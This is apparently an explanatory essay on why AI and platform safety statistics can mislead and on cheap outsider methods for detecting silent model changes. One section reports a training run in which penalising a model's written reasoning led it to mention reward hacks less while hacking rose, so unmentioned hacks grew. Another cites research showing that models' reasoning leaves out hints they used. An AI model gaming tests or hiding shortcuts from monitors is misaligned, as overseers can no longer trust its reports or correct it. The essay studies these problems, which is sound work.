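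Meta's reports reveal much less about hateful conduct, the category whose rules Meta had loosened. Meta did not list it among the exceptions in any of the four summaries, so the published rate presumably held fairly steady. Under the looser rules, the rate could hold steady even if people saw more of the content that Meta used to ban.

By contrast, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. This could be true even if prevalence was flat, because the group counted comments, while Meta estimates hateful content's share of views. A comment far down a long thread may have almost no readers. The group can also use a broader definition of hate than Meta's, and it campaigns for stricter moderation, so its choice of what to count deserves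 as much scrutiny as Meta's. The headline attributes the rise to the looser standards, but people may also have become more hostile for other reasons.

### Percentages with a convenient denominator

Facebook used to cite its proactive rate as evidence that it dealt well with hate speech. In 2021 this rate was about 97%, meaning that Facebook found about 97% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. But documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed that year included an internal estimate that the company might be acting on as little as 3–5% of the hate speech on Facebook.

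Both numbers can be right because they have different denominators. If F is the number of posts the company finds itself, U the number it acts on after a user's report, and T the total number of posts that break the rule, then

proactive rate = F / (F + U)

share acted on = (F + U) / T

Suppose there are 10,000 hateful posts on Facebook. The company finds and removes 388 of them, and removes another 12 after users report them. Its proactive rate, the share of removed posts that it found before users reported them, is 97%, although it has removed only 4% of the hateful posts. If users then lose faith in reporting and flag six posts instead of 12, the proactive rate rises to 98.5%, even though Facebook removes six fewer posts.

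Guy Rosen, who was in charge of integrity at Facebook, replied in 2021 that the focus should be on how much hate speech people saw, not how much the company removed. He said Facebook also reduced the reach of posts that it wasn't sure enough to remove. His argument is reasonable, because a platform that leaves most hateful posts up but shows them to hardly anyone may do better than one that removes half of them after they have spread. It is also a reason not to rely on the proactive rate, which Meta still publicises. The New Indian Express's *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them proactively. That rate is useful to know, since nobody should have to see such material in order to report it, but it doesn't measure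 how much Meta missed.

The proactive rate can still reveal a change in method. In early 2025 it fell across a range of policy areas, partly because Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes. Prevalence stayed mostly flat, so someone who followed only that measure could have missed the change.

Meta's figures on mistakes have a similar weakness. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported that about one in ten of its removals was wrong, and also that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 items people posted. The first figure matters more to someone whose post has disappeared. The second would improve if people posted more harmless content, even if Meta made the same number of mistakes.

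The number of mistakes also falls when a platform removes less. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argued that this partly explained Meta's claim to have halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By the summer Meta put the reduction at more than 75%. Its published error rates suggest that better accuracy was not the main reason. In December 2024, Meta estimated that between one and two in ten removals may have been mistakes. In the third quarter of 2025 the worldwide figure was under 10% on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram. If the error rate in the United States fell from 15% to 10% and removals stayed the same, the number of mistakes would fall by a third. To cut it by 75%, Meta would also have had to reduce its removals by more than 60%. This is only a rough guide, because the published rates don't cover exactly the same places and content.

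Removing less may have been the right decision, since wrongly deleting someone's post is also a harm. To judge whether it was, readers would need to know both how many violations Meta missed and how many wrongful removals it avoided.

### Averages and rounding

Suppose the prevalence of harmful content on a platform, measured as a share of views, is 0.10% in every language, and one language accounts for 2% of all views. If prevalence in that language triples to 0.30%, the global figure rises from 0.100% to 0.104%. A report that gives only the global figure, rounded to two decimal places, would still show 0.10% and hide the increase.

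Google DeepMind avoided this problem in its card for Gemini 3.8 Flash by reporting multilingual tests separately. Violations rose by 5.4 points in those tests and fell by 0.4 points in its text tests. A combined score that gave the text tests nine-tenths of the weight would have shown a rise of just 0.18 points.

Rounding also makes small changes hard to interpret. Meta usually gives prevalence as a range, and in the first quarter of 2025 its range for bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. The true increase could have been anything from zero to a third. Meta called the increase small, but a third more bullying would matter greatly to the people being bullied.

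Averages over time can hide brief faults. Readers know from Meta's voluntary disclosure that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025. If they had exactly doubled for one week of a 13-week quarter, the quarter's total would have risen by less than 8%.

### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

AI developers often want to know whether a model cheats. During training, a model may learn to earn a high score without doing the task, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an easy way to look for hacking is to search the reasoning for signs of it.

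A mistake at Google produced a good test of that method. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, so the model could lose points for discussing a shortcut. According to Google's longer safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

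Monitoring only the vocabulary would have suggested that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter. Out of every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned 89 and did not mention 11. If the total rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end, of which it mentioned 80 and did not mention 46. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10%. The 61% fall in the vocabulary therefore exaggerates even the decline in mentioned hacks, possibly because the model used fewer of the telltale words each time.

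In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the hacking terms stayed at roughly the same level, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the decline. The evidence is limited because Google analysed a small existing run instead of designing an experiment, and because a solution can have features associated with hacking without being a hack. The run was not part of any production model, so these numbers are evidence about the measure, not about how Gemini behaves for users. Google concluded that it should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

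Written reasoning was an incomplete record even without such a penalty. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models on questions that came with hints about the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is exceptionally good at this, and that nobody knew when the model came out because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist. If a developer compares two versions by counting confessions in their reasoning, the version that controls its reasoning better may look more honest. Checking the finished work, as Google did here, takes more work but doesn't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning.

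### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT's default model had reduced undesirable replies to people in distress by 65–80%. The company had deployed the update on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company supports the claim with estimates from real conversations, automated tests and ratings by clinicians. Converted into reductions in undesirable replies, the results are:

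| Subject of the conversation | Real traffic | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 89% (from 73% of replies to 8%) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

All of the results show improvement, so the replies very likely did improve by OpenAI's standards, but the size of the improvement varies. Some of that variation comes from the choice of baseline, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5.

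The automated scores are the easiest to misread. OpenAI built each test from more than 1,000 conversations, selected because they were likely to produce bad replies. It warns that the error rates are not representative of ordinary use. The older model's replies complied 27% of the time in the psychosis and mania test, but this does not mean that it responded badly to about three-quarters of users with those symptoms. The comparison between the older and newer models would also favour the newer one if OpenAI had picked some conversations because the older one failed on them.

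The estimates from real traffic are closer to what users experienced because they cover the deployed system, which around the same time had begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. But OpenAI gives only the percentage reduction, not the rate of undesirable replies before or after it. A 65% reduction could mean that undesirable replies fell from 40% to 14% of these conversations, or from 2% to 0.7%. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether ChatGPT is safe enough for a vulnerable relative.

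Relevant conversations are difficult to find because they are so rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, and acknowledges that its detection system flags some harmless ones. Suppose that 100 messages in a million contain such signs. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.02% of the rest will flag 290 messages, more than two-thirds of them by mistake. If OpenAI halved the false alarms, the detector would flag 190. The apparent prevalence would fall by about a third with no change in users' mental health. The measured failure rate could also rise, since ChatGPT presumably handles false alarms better than real crises.

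OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model how to reply and to track its performance. The model should therefore score well by those guides, whether or not the guides describe what helps people most. The ratings that psychiatrists and psychologists gave more than 1,800 replies are a useful check on this. These clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

That level of disagreement may help explain why the clinicians found smaller improvements. Suppose each clinician misjudges about 15% of replies at random, so that two of them agree about 75% of the time. If undesirable replies really fell from 40% to 8%, their ratings would show a fall from 43% to about 20%, making an 80% reduction look like one of just over 50%. Real disagreement isn't random, because some clinicians have stricter standards than others, but it would still be a mistake to treat the smaller improvements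 they found as the true ones.

Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, objected in The New York Times that the company had published how common mental health crises were among its users without giving rates for earlier months. OpenAI had estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but without earlier figures, readers couldn't tell whether such conversations were becoming more common. Even with those figures, a trend would mainly reflect who uses ChatGPT and what they talk about. To measure a change in ChatGPT's behaviour, readers need the rate of bad replies before and after the update, which the announcement also lacks.

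OpenAI committed to adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. In May 2026, it published a post about risks that become clear only over time. In internal testing, OpenAI found that replies in everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without a new feature called safety summaries. This test compared two set-ups, so it doesn't extend the October 2025 traffic estimates.

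### Changing a measure without losing the trend

Companies have good reason to change their measures, because the old ones are often bad. If reviewers miss a third of the nudity in a sample, the company should train them, even if that makes the series inconsistent. AI developers also have to replace tests that every model passes. OpenAI was honest about this problem in its October post, warning that its tools would evolve and that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones", but the warning still leaves readers without a trend.

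The usual remedy for a change in method is an overlap period, in which the company publishes results under both methods for the same months. Meta did this in May 2022 when it changed how it counted links. Both sets of lists covered the same quarter, so any difference between them had to come from the method and not from Facebook's users or its ranking.

With rates, an overlap also makes it possible to adjust the older figures:

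adjusted old figure = old figure × (new method's result in the overlap / old method's result in the overlap)

Suppose that in one quarter the old reviewers find a prevalence of 0.065% and the retrained ones find 0.10% in the same sample. Applying the same ratio to an earlier figure of 0.05% would raise it to about 0.077%. This adjustment assumes that the old reviewers had always missed the same proportion, which is a less safe assumption for older figures. Having both groups review the same samples for two or three quarters would show whether the proportion is stable.

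An overlap is easiest to create when the company can rerun the test. OpenAI gave GPT-5 and its successor the same new test, so the 27% and the 92% are comparable. With real traffic, it would have to apply the new detection system to old conversations, but it may have deleted some of them or have good privacy reasons not to analyse them. In that case, it could run the old and new detectors side by side from now on. Meta could do the same with AI labelling by having people label part of each sample.

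A company that has abandoned a rule on principle could still count the posts that would have broken it, and publish the figure as a measure of what people see, without calling those posts violations. Meta, for instance, believes its old hate speech rules suppressed legitimate debate, and might object to a figure that makes the newly permitted posts look like a failure. But if the figure only described what people see, readers who agree with the new rules could even take a rise as a sign that the rules are working.

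Companies could often publish a comparison between old and improved measurements with little extra work. When Meta wrote in August 2025 that views of nudity on Instagram had not really increased, it presumably had such a comparison. Publishing it would have let readers check the claim.

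## How outsiders can check a report

Anyone who can use a chatbot can test it without waiting for the company's figures. An outsider can send the same questions on two dates and compare the answers. Researchers call this a black-box test because it uses only the system's inputs and outputs. The outsider controls the inputs, chooses the measure and decides what to publish, which avoids several of the problems with company reports. But outsiders can choose misleading measures too, as happened in the best-known early example.

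### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test asked the models whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

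Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the paper they were answering contained no evidence of lost capability. They gave the models 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. A model that always guesses "prime" gets full marks on a test made up of primes.

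Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own:

| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes identified correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites identified correctly | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Average length of answer | 638 characters | 4 characters |

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of prime and composite numbers in the test, just as a company's failure rate depends on what users ask. About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the test, are prime. On a random selection from that range, the March version would score about 73% and the June version about 89%. If 24% of the numbers were prime, both versions would score 77%.

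These figures don't show how well the March version could actually test for primes. It did better on composites than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, but their test left out numbers with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise. A program that labelled as composite every number ending in 5 or an even digit, and labelled the rest as prime, would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, apart from arithmetic errors. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the models usually listed the possible divisors without trying them.

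The coding test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, they found that the share that worked had risen from 52% to 70%. The June version was therefore worse for a business that fed the output straight into its own software, which would have stopped working, but better for someone copying code out of a chat window.

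Both sides agreed that behaviour had changed. But the two snapshots had dates in their names, so this was not a silent update. The study also cannot show how common such large changes are, because Chen and colleagues picked their tasks to demonstrate that substantial drift exists. They mention another project, ChatLog, which found that most shifts on common benchmarks were under 5%.

### Detecting a change with a single letter

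Repeating a benchmark every day soon becomes expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They propose a much cheaper method:

1. Send the model the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
2. Record the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. APIs that supply them list between 5 and 20.
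3. Repeat this N times on each of two dates, and average each token's log probability for each date. If a token is missing from one of the lists, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
4. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring the sign, and average these differences.
5. Shuffle the 2N replies at random between the two dates and calculate the result again. Do this many times.

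The statistic in the fourth step is

S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

where n is the number of different tokens and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the averages for token i on the two dates. The shuffling is a permutation test. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles produce a value as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The averages are necessary because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model has not changed. Providers process requests in batches and on different machines, which slightly alters the calculation. A one-letter prompt is enough because retraining or compressing a model typically changes all of its weights, which affects its response to almost any input.

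Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data. Checking every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. (An endpoint is an address at which one company serves one model.) They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

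They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities had typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7, so the count leaves out many smaller changes that the method could detect in the laboratory. They used this rule instead of the permutation test because, with a 1% threshold and hourly checks, the test would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint every year by chance alone.

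Most of the monitoring covered open-weight models, but that explains only part of their share of the changes. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure accounted for about a quarter of the monitoring time and had about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year. The other companies, nearly all of which host models made by other developers, had about 1.1. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. People can keep an open-weight model fixed by downloading it, but if they rent access, they get whatever the host is running. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

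### Methods that need only the answers

Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that works without them by looking for prompts for which a model's top candidate outputs are almost equally likely.

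With randomness turned off, a model should always choose its most probable token. But if two tokens are nearly tied, tiny fluctuations in the calculation can change which one it chooses, so the same prompt gets different answers. Even a small change to the model is likely to break the tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time.

To find such prompts, B3IT sends many very short ones three times each and keeps five that produce more than one answer. It collects 50 answers to each as a baseline, then sends each prompt three more times at every check. A model that is evenly split between two answers will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases, but it will do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

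In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, B3IT detected eight lasting changes. The host Together AI had announced one of them in its changelog. On 29 January 2026, it had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly monitoring with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, which is more than log-probability tracking costs, but a research group could easily afford it.

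Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use more data for each check. Their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests, always from the same set of prompts, and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content. For each prompt it then calculates

D = 2 · E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are replies from the earlier date, Y and Y′ are replies from the later one, and E is the average distance between such pairs. D is close to zero if replies from different dates differ no more than replies from the same date. The prompts stay the same after a change, whereas B3IT may need new ones because the old ties are gone.

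In controlled tests, Stability Monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and coarser rounding of the weights at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in randomness. In real use, it flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

### What an alert leaves open

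The Parasail case also shows the main limit of these methods. The alert was correct, but it did not show whether the new hardware made the answers better, worse or just slightly different. In one of the 37 changes that log-probability tracking found, the tokens were different but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software split up text. A change that made a model more willing to help with a crime would also have added one to that count.

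An alert also does not show who is affected. The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 lay outside the API, so no API monitor could have detected them. Few checks would have caught Anthropic's routing fault in early August 2025. A monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server on only about one day in six, and a single odd reply would barely have changed its averages.

To find out whether a change matters, outsiders have to test the behaviour they care about. Kaplan (2026) describes tests of this kind in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. One has 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would turn down resources or influence that it doesn't need for its task. He had every model answer everything twice, to see how much the results varied when nothing had changed. Two of the 40 comparisons seemed to show a difference,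 which is what chance would predict.

The test could reliably detect a shift of about 3 percentage points in a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions, so lowering it from 3 points to 1.5 would take 120 questions, and lowering it to 0.75 would take 480. When Kaplan finds no change, he also reports how large a change he could have missed. Company reports that describe a result as "unchanged" would be much more useful if they included this figure.

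A careful test can still miss a large change if it uses the wrong settings. Kaplan trained versions of a small open-weight model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful and the model reasoned before answering, its score on the 30 questions was indistinguishable from that of a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it scored 30 points lower. An outsider who tested only the default setting would have missed this drop, but it would have affected customers who turned reasoning off to save money. Kaplan tested only two small models, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial products.

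Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT through both its website and its API. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Research assistants copied every message by hand and graded the replies for behaviour such as flattery, reinforcing delusions and suggesting outside help. On the website, GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often as through the API and showed harmful behaviour about half as often. OpenAI offers the API versions used in this study specifically so that people can evaluate how the chat models behave.

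When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the August 2025 API test in October, ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed, while GPT-4o's had stayed about the same. GPT-4o's stable result makes it less likely that the reversal came from graders becoming stricter or more lenient. The name they used for ChatGPT-5 was an alias, which can point to different model versions over time, and this may explain the change. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the test had only 14 scenarios and the graders agreed only moderately on individual replies.

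Outsiders also need a baseline from before the change, and they often can't measure one afterwards. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models attempt to persuade people on harmful topics. Google replaced the Gemini version under study twice while the test was in development. In categories such as committing physical violence, the final version made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. The researchers could make this comparison because they had already run a version of the test on the older models, which Google was withdrawing.

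Businesses that build on a model have the best reason to keep such baselines. Chishti and colleagues suggest that these businesses write down what their product may and may not do, test each category of risk separately, and block any update that fails. This works if the provider keeps the old snapshot available, but a silent update reaches customers before the business can test it.

### Permission to test

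Some contracts restrict the testing that these methods depend on. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they examined restrict benchmarking or have terms that might cover it. Cohere bans use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which they could try to apply to an audit. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was reportedly among Anthropic's concerns.

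OpenAI is a direct competitor, so that case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Researchers have also published many tests of these companies' models. The clauses matter most for long-term monitoring, because a company that closes an account mid-study ends the series, and the researcher may not be able to recover the missing months. Fear of losing access could also discourage people from publishing unwelcome results.

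Technical restrictions can also hinder audits unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. Log-probability tracking relies on requests for a single output token, which is below that minimum.

### Feeds and the 2020 election study

Feeds are harder to test than chatbots because an outsider can't test Facebook with the same friends, posts and past clicks on two different dates. The Markup had to pay a panel of users to share what they saw. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow public posts.

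Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers request publicly available data from the largest services. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security weakness. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

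To study changes in ranking, researchers would need to know which posts the system could have shown, which it did show, and when the ranking rules changed. A dispute over Facebook's role in the 2020 US election shows why the dates of those changes matter.

Facebook gave a group of academics unusual access to run experiments around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), by Guess and others, reports an experiment that moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months, while a comparison group kept the usual ranked feed. The chronological feed contained more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but it had no significant effect on political polarisation.

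Random assignment meant that both groups used Facebook during the same weeks and news events, but it could not keep the ranking constant. Around the election, Facebook introduced temporary emergency measures against misinformation, which changed the comparison group's feed. Bagchi and others, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), found that these measures had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed. They argued that readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

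Suppose that untrustworthy sources normally supply 4% of posts in the ranked feed and 3% in a chronological one, and that emergency measures cut the ranked figure to 2%. An experiment during the emergency would find that ranking reduces exposure to these sources by a third, while the same experiment a few months earlier would have found that ranking increases it by a third. Both results would be correct for the system in use at the time.

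In the original study's defence, it measured the feed Facebook was actually running and made a sound comparison with the alternative. The criticism is about whether the finding on untrustworthy sources applies to other periods, and it bears less directly on the finding about polarisation. Facebook had also announced temporary steps against election misinformation in November 2020. But to adjust the result, readers would need to know when each measure began and ended and how strongly it affected the feed, which a general announcement does not tell them. Meta took the 2023 experiments as further support for its view that there is little evidence that its platforms' main features alone cause harmful polarisation. That reading also depends on which version of the feed the experiments tested.

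### Making changes easier to verify

The simplest remedy is to identify each version by a content hash, a short code computed from its contents. Git works this way, and so does Replicate, which hosts other developers' models and keeps old versions available. According to Abraham and Bucknall, a tester who records the hash can later check that a deployment is identical to the one tested. This takes little effort, and a developer that keeps its weights secret could also publish hashes, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from them. Users still have to trust the company to run the version that the hash identifies.

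Cryptographic attestation would reduce the need for that trust. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a system that runs the model inside a protected part of the hardware. The hardware records the model's weights and settings at startup and signs every answer, so an auditor can confirm which configuration produced it. The signature would reveal a swapped model even if the company had tuned the replacement to behave the same way on the auditor's questions.

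Ristea and Mavroudis write that attestation at commercial scale would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that AI companies don't yet have. Attestation also fails if the company controls every part of the attestation system. A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer would need less trust, but Chauvin and colleagues note that such proofs take several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. For now, attestation makes most sense where a regulator needs to know that a product is still the one it approved. Even then, it proves only that the configuration is the same, and can't show whether a new configuration behaves differently.

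Disclosure rules could cover more companies sooner. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

| What changes | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Capabilities or refusals shift beyond a set threshold, or a dangerous new capability appears | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift beyond a set threshold | Update the documentation |
| The company alters a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or routing | Record the change in a log within a fixed period |

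The rule on components would be the most useful to readers of a company's reports. It doesn't depend on the developer's view of what is "substantial", and a dated log would let outsiders check whether a published figure changed when the system did. The rule would have covered the instruction that made Claude Code brief, and the changes to Grok's prompt. The thresholds in the other two rules are harder to set, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations.

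Companies would object to the expense of logging and evaluating changes, since they may change some components many times a week. But an automatic log would be fairly cheap, and most changes would not require a full evaluation. Outsiders could use tests that cost a few dollars a year to decide when an expensive test is worth running. A rule requiring the log would need to exempt routine repairs, or the important entries would be hard to find among thousands of trivial ones.

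Companies have a stronger reason to keep the contents of a change secret than to keep its date secret. A company can report that it altered a filter on 4 March without explaining how the filter works. But even the date could help attackers, who might rush to probe a new safeguard for weaknesses, so for sensitive components the company could tell a regulator immediately and the public a few weeks later.

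Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for people who test systems in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Attackers could pretend to be researchers, so the protection might require testers to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a set period. Allowing notification after the test would be better, because a company that knows about a test in advance could give the tester's account special treatment.

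The hardest problem is that companies can train their models to do well on known tests. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some questions public, so that anyone can repeat the test, and others private. The private questions would change over time, and testers would send them from different accounts and places to make them look like ordinary use. If the public results stayed the same while the private ones changed, the company might have tuned its model to the public questions.

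Private test questions create some of the same problems that outsiders complain about in company reports. When testers replace the questions, they can't compare new results with earlier ones unless they run the old and new sets side by side for a while. Other people also can't check a result that depends on secret questions. Testers could fix this by publishing each private set and the answers they collected when they retire it.
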